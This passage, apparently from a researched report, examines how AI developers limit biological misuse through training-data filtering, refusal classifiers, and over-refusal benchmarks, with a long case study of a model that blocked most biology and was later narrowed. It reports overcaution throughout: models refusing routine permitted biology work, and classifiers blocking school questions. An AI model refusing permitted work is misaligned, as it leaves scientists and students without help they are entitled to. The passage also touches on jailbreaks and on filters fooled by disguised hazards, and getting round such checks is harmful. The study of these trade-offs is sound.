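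Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the hazard. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens. A filter with the same error rate would have let the model learn from all 144 million. SGTM also weakened the model's English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

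In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a model trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They measured how well each model predicted text in each field, relative to an unfiltered model.

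| Method | Biology forgotten | General knowledge | Biology-adjacent fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, biology only | Least | Slightly better | Worse |
| Filter, biology and adjacent fields | More | Slightly better | Worst |
| SGTM | Most | Slightly worse | Between the two filters |

The filtered models improved slightly on general knowledge because they were trained with the same amount of computation, but less of it went to biology. SGTM weakened general knowledge as much as wasting 5% of the training computation would have, which is several times the computation needed to run O'Brien and colleagues' filter. But SGTM removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter and preserved more knowledge of adjacent fields. For any given level of knowledge in those fields, SGTM's model had less biology knowledge than either filtered model.

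SGTM was also about as durable as filtering. Retraining took 350 steps to restore the model's biology knowledge after SGTM or the strict filter and 325 after the weaker filter, but only 50 after RMU. All these results come from a model with 254 million parameters, which is too small for a useful WMDP score, so it isn't clear how many answers a working biologist would lose.

### Biological design models without viruses

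Some AI models work with protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations or design new molecules. Their developers often release the weights publicly. Two of these models were trained without certain viral data: Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the exclusion made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but made little difference for other proteins.

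Maiwald and colleagues measured the loss by training protein models at five sizes, with and without viral proteins. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by an average of 0.124 across 31 viral experiments, but barely changed it across 186 non-viral ones. The gap grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Virologists would therefore gain less than other biologists as filtered models grew.

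The capability loss was not greatest for the most dangerous viruses. The correlation dropped by 0.342 for the family that includes HIV but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. In filling in hidden parts of a sequence, most of the loss was on human viruses that Maiwald and colleagues had not classed as pathogens of concern. One likely reason is that the unfiltered model was best at the HIV family and had less ability to lose on others.

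A narrower exclusion could sacrifice less useful capability relative to the hazard it removes. In a 650-million-parameter model, excluding only viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the data, compared with 4.8% for the broader exclusion, yet did nearly two thirds as much damage to viral predictions overall. The damage was largely limited to the excluded families, so a developer could probably leave out the few most worrying families and keep most of the model's capability in virology.

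Retraining on the missing sequences cost at most about $80 in computing time and restored nearly all of the lost performance, though the model did slightly worse on non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues also cite work in which retraining Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of its dual-use capabilities, though nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been without the exclusion. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* adds that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it.

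The low price of retraining a model helps legitimate virologists as much as attackers, since most of the relevant sequences are public. Only people who can't retrain a model lose the capability. They include some would-be attackers and laboratories without a machine-learning specialist.

### Who can get the capability back

A company that hosts its own model can switch off a classifier for one customer or correct its rules after complaints, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The gap in a filtered model's knowledge, however, affects every user until the company trains the model further or replaces it.

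The company also has to choose what to leave out before it knows which uses will matter. The rule for a single request doesn't help, because the company has to weigh all the harm that removing the knowledge would prevent over the model's lifetime against all the useful answers the model could no longer give. Outsiders can't check that judgment, because the companies that mention filtering don't disclose exactly what they removed or how much. Stella Biderman, one of *Deep Ignorance*'s researchers, told Fortune that AI companies "are incredibly secretive" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

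A developer can train a second, unfiltered model for vetted users, but this roughly doubles the cost of training. SGTM produces both versions in one run, because the model keeps its dangerous knowledge until the developer deletes the weights reserved for it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using a method called GRAM. They gave an 800-million-parameter model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could then turn on virology for one customer and cybersecurity for another.

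GRAM closely matched separately filtered models and took one training run instead of five. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM removed much more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, but they don't know how the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would affect the separation. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible where dangerous and useful capabilities overlap heavily. The same overlap causes unlearning to damage useful capabilities.

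O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy that exploits the open-book weakness. A company could give only trusted users' models access to a database of dual-use documents. Those models could then look up the missing facts, though they might still lack the fluency that comes from training on a whole field.

### Models whose weights are public

Filtering makes the most sense for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. A classifier is a separate program, so someone running a downloaded model can leave it out. Brief retraining can remove refusals and reverse most unlearning. The developer cannot vet the users, watch what they do or recall the copies. Filtering is one of the few safeguards that stay with the model, though deleting SGTM's reserved weights or GRAM's modules before release could have a similar effect. Fortune reports that OpenAI says it filtered hazardous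 biosecurity material from the training data of its open-weight model.

For a hosted model, filtering the training data is a second line of defense. If an attacker gets past the classifier, the model still lacks the dangerous knowledge. But the company already has safeguards that it can adjust for individual users, so it has less reason to accept a loss of capability that affects all of them.

It is uncertain whether filtering will work better or worse on much larger models. Roland and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues both found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) saw the same trend in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. But Shilov and colleagues point out that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model seems to stay roughly constant as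 models grow, so a larger training set needs a more accurate filter to give the same protection.

The protection also depends on how hard the missing material is to find. With protein models, an attacker can download the excluded sequences and undo the exclusion for less than $80, so a developer should accept very little loss of other capabilities from excluding them. Filtering a language model's training data may justify a larger loss, because an attacker would first have to assemble a collection of dangerous documents.

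## Biology requests refused: three benchmarks from 2026

Outsiders can count a model's refusals more easily than the gaps in its knowledge. Over-refusal is a system's refusal of requests that it should answer. Testing for it began with XSTest, which used 250 safe prompts to show that models refuse harmless requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones. OR-Bench expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts. According to Weidener and colleagues, it found across 32 models that those with stronger safety training tended to over-refuse more.

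Three benchmarks published between May and July 2026 test for over-refusal in biology. They suggest very different rates of it, mainly because their makers chose different requests to represent harmless work.

### RefusalBench

Weidener and colleagues all work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence. In their own work, they had noticed one provider answering a routine prompt that another refused in the same week, so as users they have an interest in fewer refusals.

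RefusalBench has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set repeats one protein-design task for targets at three levels of risk, which Weidener and colleagues call benign, borderline and dual-use. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin on the US list of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins under special legal controls. The researchers sent every prompt to each of 19 models five times and had a panel of AI models classify the answers.

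The refusal rates of 0.1% to 94.6% in their abstract count both outright refusals and answers that deflect or change the task. One passage in the results gives 0.6% to 94.9%, probably because the methods section defines refusal differently, counting empty or off-topic responses instead of deflections. The table uses the abstract's definition. Its last two columns show results on 15 additional prompts that any model should refuse, and Youden's J for the dual-use and benign prompts.

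| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | Clearly dangerous refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96% | 0.132 |
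| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.004 |

Anthropic's four models refused 44% of the benign prompts, compared with 13% for the other companies' models. After adjusting for the task and the risk level, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 78, because they tested only four Anthropic models. They found no sign that a provider's home region affected refusals, though the panel was too small to rule out an effect.

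Most of Anthropic's refusals seem to come from a filter around the model, because the large majority in a follow-up test arrived as blocked responses from Anthropic's system. The follow-up also varied the instructions sent with each request. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work, its refusals of benign prompts rose from 42% to 62%, although this part of the test used only 12 benign prompts. Instructions affected Amazon's Nova Pro far more. It went from refusing nothing to refusing 87% of all prompts when told to refuse if in doubt.

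Refusal rates also varied by task. When the target was an ordinary human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict its structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. They refused every request to make a protein more stable, though there were only three such prompts. A drug developer would therefore lose much more of the models' help than a researcher who only wants to know a protein's structure.

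Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of a developer accepting more collateral loss for no visible gain. Its J was 65% lower than in the two previous versions. It refused 23 prompts that they had usually answered, of which 21 were benign and two borderline. Refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression, but their test could hardly have shown an improvement, since the earlier versions already refused every clearly dangerous prompt too. A stricter filter may have stopped more disguised requests, but RefusalBench doesn't include any. Their live results table later added Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of the benign prompts. That is better than Opus 4.7 but worse than Opus 4.6, though two of the three AI judges had changed.

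Grok 4.20's top score depends on treating the dual-use prompts as requests that a model should refuse. If the formula uses the clearly dangerous prompts instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922, close to Grok's 0.970. Gemini answered most of the dual-use prompts and almost none of the clearly dangerous ones. Whether that is nearly ideal or a failure depends on whether one thinks a model should help a vaccine researcher with a toxin.

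### BioSecBench-Refusal

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find a hazard that the user has hidden, whereas RefusalBench's prompts state the target openly. Fourteen experts wrote 46 tasks with a hidden hazard and 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. In one hazardous task, the user asks how to produce and purify a protein described in an attached file, and the agent has to work out from the sequence that the protein is toxic. In one routine task, the user asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research.

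The benchmark comes from LatchBio and its partner American Wetware. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers, describing the daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". LatchBio also has a commercial stake. According to its *Latch Biosecurity*, it offers identity checks on people who apply to AI labs for access, and labs would need these checks more if they replaced blanket refusals with trusted access.

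Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with the software that runs it as an agent. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every configuration refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. The two refusal rates were strongly correlated across configurations (0.91).

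Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to wording. The routine tasks contained words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the task writers kept obvious warning signs out of the hazardous ones. If a configuration refused more hazardous tasks because it assessed the biology more accurately, it wouldn't need to refuse more routine work too.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because half of the configurations ran Anthropic models, and companies that set different thresholds on the same good detector would also produce two rates that rise together. The stronger evidence is that routine work was refused more often than hidden hazards, since a detector that recognised the hazards should refuse them more often than routine work at almost any threshold. But the test's design makes this result likely for any filter that relies on wording. The test shows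 that such a filter can be fooled, but provides little evidence of how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use.

The source of the refusals supports the same explanation. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused only another 4%. A blocked task never reaches the model, so the model cannot examine the attached file.

Letting models reason more had mixed results. When Wintermute and colleagues asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were simply asked to do them. But in one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. Detection rose by a few points, while the share of routine work lost rose by roughly 16 points. These figures are preliminary because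 the filters left few decisions to the models.

Wintermute and colleagues warn that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe and that an ideal agent might refuse some of them. A safeguard that refuses one is stricter than the journals that published the work, which may be reasonable, since a journal article, unlike an agent, doesn't help readers carry out the next experiment. They also argue that a consumer assistant and a platform for verified scientists should have different standards. On this view, a 74% refusal rate could be right for a consumer assistant even if it would be absurd on a platform for verified scientists.

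Of the models LatchBio had tested, only the latest version of Grok 4.6 refused more than half of the hazardous tasks while answering more than half of the routine ones. Nearly all its refusals came from the model's own reasoning. It would help neutralise a toxin but refused to redesign one, and it recognised viral genomes that the testers had cut into fragments. Earlier versions had done considerably worse.

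This is good evidence that better detection can reduce both kinds of error, although "more than half" still allows many mistakes. According to LatchBio's job advertisement *Bioinformatics Engineer* (2026), AI labs use the company's benchmarks to train models as well as evaluate them. A model trained on similar tasks might do better on this test than on unfamiliar ones.

Unlike Grok, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one benchmark in LatchBio's wider set of biology tests. It refused some work on the human genome, such as assessing how genetic variants affect a patient's response to a drug, but never refused tasks on model organisms such as mice and zebrafish. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, so users lost that work. The software around the model also made a large difference. On another benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused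 17% of tasks under one agent program and 49% under another.

### BioTIER

SecureBio, which made BioTIER, works to prevent biological catastrophes and tests AI models before release. Its interests differ from those of the frustrated users behind the other two benchmarks. Several AI companies helped fund BioTIER's development, but *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) states that funders had no role in its design or analysis.

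Fifteen experts wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts, which fall into three risk sets:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio wants models to refuse these to everyone except specially vetted safety testers.
- **Biomedical DURC** has 149 prompts on "dual-use research of concern", such as general methods for engineering viruses. SecureBio would let verified scientists have the answers and refuse everyone else.
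- **Related Biology** has 144 prompts that models should always answer. They include ordinary laboratory problems and general questions about risky topics, such as how epidemiologists model an outbreak.

Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. The first two sets contain the risky prompts, and the third contains the permitted ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky prompts, the highest share of any model, but answered 76.3% of the permitted ones, the lowest share. Most models answered more than 98% of the permitted prompts, and SecureBio describes over-refusal as "a minority failure mode".

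SecureBio attributes most of the remaining over-refusal to judgment calls near the boundary of dangerous knowledge. The results for Sonnet 4.6 partly support this. It usually refused 23 of the 60 permitted prompts close to the boundary, but also 10 of the 84 other permitted prompts, including half of those on protein engineering. It also usually answered six of the 12 prompts on one of the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio does not name. Most of the 52 models answered all 12. Even the strictest safeguard could therefore become both safer and more useful by refusing more prompts on that topic and fewer on protein engineering.

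The risky-set score also counts some collateral loss as safety. Refusing a Biomedical DURC prompt improves a model's score, although SecureBio thinks a verified scientist should get the answer. These prompts make up 37% of the risky set, so a virologist using a model that refuses 96% of the set would lose most of that help.

### Cheap and expensive gains

Marshall and colleagues tested four models again in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of risky prompts, up from 45.5% in May, while the share of permitted prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. It therefore refused about 111 more risky prompts and at most three more permitted ones. Google had apparently added a filter outside the model, since none of the refusals came from such a filter in May and almost all of them did in July.

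SecureBio takes this as evidence that a model can become safer without over-refusing. That seems right for a model with weak safeguards, because the first safety gains usually add the fewest refusals of permitted prompts. Near the top of the scale, further gains add more of them. Compared with Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 refused about six more risky prompts and at least 14 more permitted ones. These are different models, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how many more permitted prompts a model would refuse under a stricter setting.

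Grok 4.20's refusals of risky prompts also fell, from 80% to 68%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 67% to 52%, with almost no change on the permitted prompts. Only Opus 4.8 was stable. A model's name is therefore not enough to identify its safeguards, and Grok 4.20's leading score on RefusalBench in May may no longer have applied by July.

### When another model will answer

One developer's strictness does less good if an attacker can use another model. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model in the BioTIER study, answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts (95%) in at least four of ten attempts per prompt. Anyone can download its weights. Adding the other 51 models raised the number of prompts answered only from 379 to 388.

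If such open-weight models were removed from the market, people could still get answers to risky prompts from closed ones. In the July tests, about 60% of the risky prompts got an answer from at least one of four leading closed models. Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total, so its refusals didn't stop anyone willing to try the other three.

If DeepSeek-V3.1 will answer a harmful request anyway, both sides of the break-even rule shrink. H, the harm side, falls to the additional harm that a stricter developer's better answer would do. B, the benefit side, falls because a biologist who gets a refusal can also turn to DeepSeek. A lower H might justify accepting less collateral loss, but because B falls too, the existence of permissive competitors doesn't automatically justify looser safeguards.

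The effect is probably greatest for simple requests that many models can answer well. For difficult requests, the best model may still help both attackers and scientists much more than its competitors would. SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones, which suggests that a strict developer mostly delays access to a capability. BioTIER can't be used to measure how much protection that delay provides, because it records only whether a model gave a substantive answer, so a wrong answer from DeepSeek counts the same as a correct one.

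### What counts as harmless

All three benchmarks showed large differences between providers, with Anthropic's models among the strictest. In all three, filters outside the model caused many of the refusals, and stricter models generally refused more harmless work, though estimates of how much vary widely.

| Benchmark | Requests treated as harmless or routine | Range of refusals on them | Range of refusals on risky requests |
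|---|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench | Protein design with human targets | 0% to 91.5% | 0% to 100% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Published research tasks, often with alarming words | 7% to 74% | 1% to 62% |
| BioTIER | General biology and basic questions on risky topics | about 0% to 23.7% | 5.6% to 96.4% |

GPT-5.5's refusal rate varied widely with the prompts. It refused 58% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench and 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, but at most about 2% of the permitted prompts in BioTIER. BioTIER's permitted prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its risky ones. They probably resemble a student's questions, whereas a working biologist more often wants help designing a molecule or analysing a data file. In SecureBio's other tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on human pathology and molecular biology, although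 GPT-5.4 answered at least about 98% of BioTIER's permitted prompts.

The benchmarks differ on whether some refusals are mistakes. BioSecBench-Refusal classes designing a protein that binds to a cobra toxin as a routine task, so a refusal counts as lost research. RefusalBench classes designing one that binds to a bacterial toxin as dual-use, so a refusal raises the model's J. Either protein could lead to a treatment. A developer that tuned its filter to do well on one benchmark could easily do worse on the other.

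### From refusals to harm and lost research

A refusal rate doesn't measure how much harm a safeguard prevents. None of the three studies tested whether an answer would let an attacker do something new. BioTIER and RefusalBench also left out jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, so an attacker might still get an answer from a model that refused every test prompt.

Some responses are hard to count as either an answer or a refusal. In RefusalBench, nine of 18 leading models often gave hedged, partial help with dual-use prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 64% of the time. Weidener and colleagues note that such a response could be anything from a full protocol with a disclaimer to harmless information on a related subject, and they count it as neither a refusal nor full compliance. Marshall and colleagues count a hedged response as an answer if it contains the substance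 of what the user requested.

The amount of research lost is just as uncertain. The tests count a refusal that delays a student by a minute the same as one that stops a drug project. They also don't measure what users do next, such as rewording the request or switching to another model. The loss grows with the length of an agent's task. If a model had an independent 10% chance of refusing each step of a five-step project, it would finish only about 59% of projects.

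BioTIER's mix of prompts is also unrealistic, with almost three risky prompts for every permitted one. If only ten requests in a million were dangerous, a model with Sonnet 4.6's BioTIER refusal rates would refuse almost 25,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one. The true figure is probably much lower, because most people's biology questions are further from the boundary between permitted and risky than many of BioTIER's. Calculating it requires refusal rates from real traffic, which developers have but outside testers don't.

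## Claude Fable 5: a developer blocks almost all biology, then narrows the block

Anthropic has published a few refusal rates from real traffic. Those from early 2025 suggested that a good filter affects most users very little. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the kind of classifier that Anthropic later extended for Fable 5. Its developers write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which topics to block and allow. A language model writes example requests and answers for each rule, and software then translates, rewords and disguises them. The classifier trains on all these examples, so it also learns to recognise jailbreaks.

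The prototype blocked about 44% of traffic because Sharma and colleagues prioritized resistance to attack over everything else. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version with narrower rules that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, the model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

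Chemists lost more than the average user. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of requests in conversations about chemistry, along with 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues had chosen the blocking thresholds to keep false positives below fixed limits, but they set those limits for general conversations and OR-Bench, and set none specifically for chemistry.

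By January 2026 the average loss had fallen further. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version of the system, run in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, flagged 0.05% of requests. A detector that reads the model's internal activity and uses very little compute checked all the traffic, then passed about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more. The system flagged fewer requests than the previous generation, and attackers found about a quarter as many serious weaknesses per attempt, so the drop in flags came from better detection and not just a looser setting.

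### Why Anthropic blocked almost everything

Five months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The company had chosen to block far more requests; its detectors hadn't become worse. Its earlier classifiers covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and in the launch announcement Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough. It was concerned that well-resourced attackers might want help with very risky research, and that models had become better at real scientific tasks.

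Anthropic later explained the design with a diagram that sorts requests into four bands: clearly harmful, dual-use, very probably harmless and clearly harmless. The classifier is meant to block the first two. It also blocks the third as a safety margin, in case a dangerous request looks slightly more innocent than it is. At launch this margin was so wide that it included most of biology.

Anthropic argues for accepting this loss because misuse of biology could be catastrophic and a user's intent is hard to judge. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and a skilled attacker can pass off weapons work as ordinary research. The company adds that such attackers exist, citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. A more precise classifier needed more research, and Anthropic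 says waiting for it would have delayed the whole model "by weeks or months".

The broad block left biologists little worse off than a delay would have, since they would have been using Opus 4.8 either way, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner. But Anthropic could also have launched Fable 5 with the older, narrow classifiers. Compared with that option, biologists lost everything Fable 5 could do for them that Opus 4.8 couldn't. The argument for the broad block therefore depends on whether the narrow classifiers were too weak for Fable 5.

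The launch announcement gives some idea of what biologists were missing. In it, Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for its own protein designers. It also says that in blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* covers these claims and also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocking the new model's response to medical researchers: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

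### A small average and a concentrated loss

Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. That could be true even if the classifier blocked all biology. If 4% of sessions involved biology and the classifier interrupted every one, the other 96% could still run without a fallback. The average mostly reflects users who seldom ask about biology, so it is almost no help in judging how the classifier affected biologists.

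Within days, the outside testing firm Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Vals scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, fell from 93% to 56%, which took Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

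A smaller test shows which subjects the blocks affected. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave the model 120 MMLU questions in June, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

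Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test's main finding is that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions per subject, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. The difference in block rates between the life sciences and mathematics is far too large to be chance.

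Individual reports are weaker evidence. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported a fallback on the first turn of essentially every session, including one in which the only input was "hello". The greeting may not have triggered the classifier. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for later models, explains that the checks also cover stored memory, files and search results. If Fable 5's checks worked the same way, stored memory about disease modelling could have triggered them. Famulare had ruled out files and tool results, but the report doesn't mention memory.

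### What the fallback saves

Vals AI's two scores also show how much capability a fallback can recover. With Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions, Fable 5 still scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, so a student with an exam question probably lost very little. The loss is larger on work that Opus 4.8 does badly. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, though the latter tasks may also have been harder.

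In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback to Opus 4.8 was automatic, but developers who used Fable 5 through its programming interface got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. In the 120-question test, which used Anthropic's coding tool, a blocked question produced an error message that could stop a larger automated job. Constantin (2026) also reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

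Patro's request to rewrite the salmon program failed on launch day, but the damage was limited. Patro later finished the rewrite, and the new version already does more than the old one. A refusal that sends someone to another tool causes some delay and irritation. The loss is serious when no other available tool can do the job, which is most likely at the frontier of research.

Users also need to know when they are getting the weaker model. Anthropic promised to tell them whenever a biology request fell back, but Famulare described the switch as silent, and the coding tool recorded it in a separate log entry that testers had to search for. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that Anthropic had originally planned to make answers to requests about developing advanced AI subtly worse. pharmaphorum, citing Wired, wrote that the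 company soon abandoned invisible downgrades. If users can't see a loss, they can't complain about it or work around it, and the developer learns less about its own mistakes.

### The August revision

Anthropic narrowed the block in early August, about eight weeks after the launch. Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that time because the company had withdrawn it after a US government order. The narrower block reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. To develop it, Anthropic described harmless uses in detail in the classifier's constitution, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on data produced from the revised rules.

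Better detection probably accounts for part of this drop. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that adding a list of harmless topics to the constitution improved resistance to attack by over 40%. Early trials also suggested that they could reduce false positives by finding topics that a classifier wrongly blocked, adding them to the harmless list and retraining. Anthropic seems to have done much the same with Fable 5. But its diagram shows the blocking boundary moving into the former safety margin, so some of the drop probably came from accepting more risk.

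The narrower block mostly helped people with everyday questions. Fable 5 became much more likely to interpret a laboratory result, explain a symptom or help with a biology course, and it could support doctors and nurses with more clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, though that model was now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". It promised access to researchers who passed vetting, and has since offered looser safeguards under its Life Sciences Verification Program.

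The 85% figure is also an average, so it can hide a concentrated loss, as the 95% figure did. Students and patients probably send far more biology questions than virologists do, so the revision could cut total fallbacks by 85% without reducing those for virologists at all.

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only when the request falls outside the topics it means to restrict. A vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus falls within those topics, so blocking it counts as a success even if the researcher is honest. Anthropic could therefore eliminate false positives without answering any more questions from professional virologists.

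### The missing false-negative rate

Neither the launch announcement nor the August update gives a false-negative rate for biology, so outsiders know roughly how much usefulness the revision restored but don't know how much it reduced protection.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten in a million biology requests are dangerous, and that the launch classifier blocked 95% of the harmless requests and missed 0.1% of the dangerous ones. Cutting the blocks by 85% would restore about 807,500 harmless answers per million requests. The missing number is the new classifier's miss rate, which determines how many more dangerous requests would get through.

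| Dangerous requests missed after the revision | Extra dangerous requests answered, per million | Harmless answers restored per extra dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no change) | 0 | no price |
| 1% | 0.09 | about 9 million |
| 10% | 0.99 | about 820,000 |

Someone who thinks one dangerous answer outweighs five million harmless ones should welcome the revision if the miss rate rose to 1% and oppose it if the rate rose to 10%. Either rate would be consistent with Anthropic's statement that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research. People outside the company can't judge the original block either, because they don't know how many more dangerous requests it stopped than a narrower one would have.

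Anthropic has some reason to be cautious about publishing, because a miss rate depends on which attacks the testers try, and a detailed breakdown could show attackers where to look. But Sharma and colleagues published the share of jailbreaks that their classifiers stopped, and Cunningham and colleagues published the number of serious weaknesses per thousand attempts. A comparable figure for Fable 5's biology classifiers, measured before and after the August change, would reveal little more to an attacker than those papers did.

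### Later models

Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1 includes a figure for the fall in false positives in cybersecurity but none for biology. For biology, Anthropic instead points to an access program developed with the US government. On a help page that also covers Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic still lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects in which it blocks "a large fraction" of dual-use requests. It also advises against using any Fable model for professional biology research. Fable 5.1 refused many times in LatchBio's tests, which suggests that biologists should take this advice literally.

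Strict safeguards have also reached Anthropic's less powerful line of models. For *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked Opus 5.5 in September to research how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps remove human cells from clinical samples before DNA sequencing. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist who also wrote the question, scored the answers. Opus 5 got 75%, and the two best open-weight models got 85%, one of them at a cost of five cents.

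A single prompt can't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses, but this refusal is a very clear example of a bad trade. It withheld nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere for a few cents, so it prevented almost no harm. According to the notice that Constantinides and Quick saw, Opus 5.5 has stronger safeguards because it is more capable. That reasoning makes sense for tasks where the extra capability matters, but here models without those safeguards did the job well.

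### Who has to prove what

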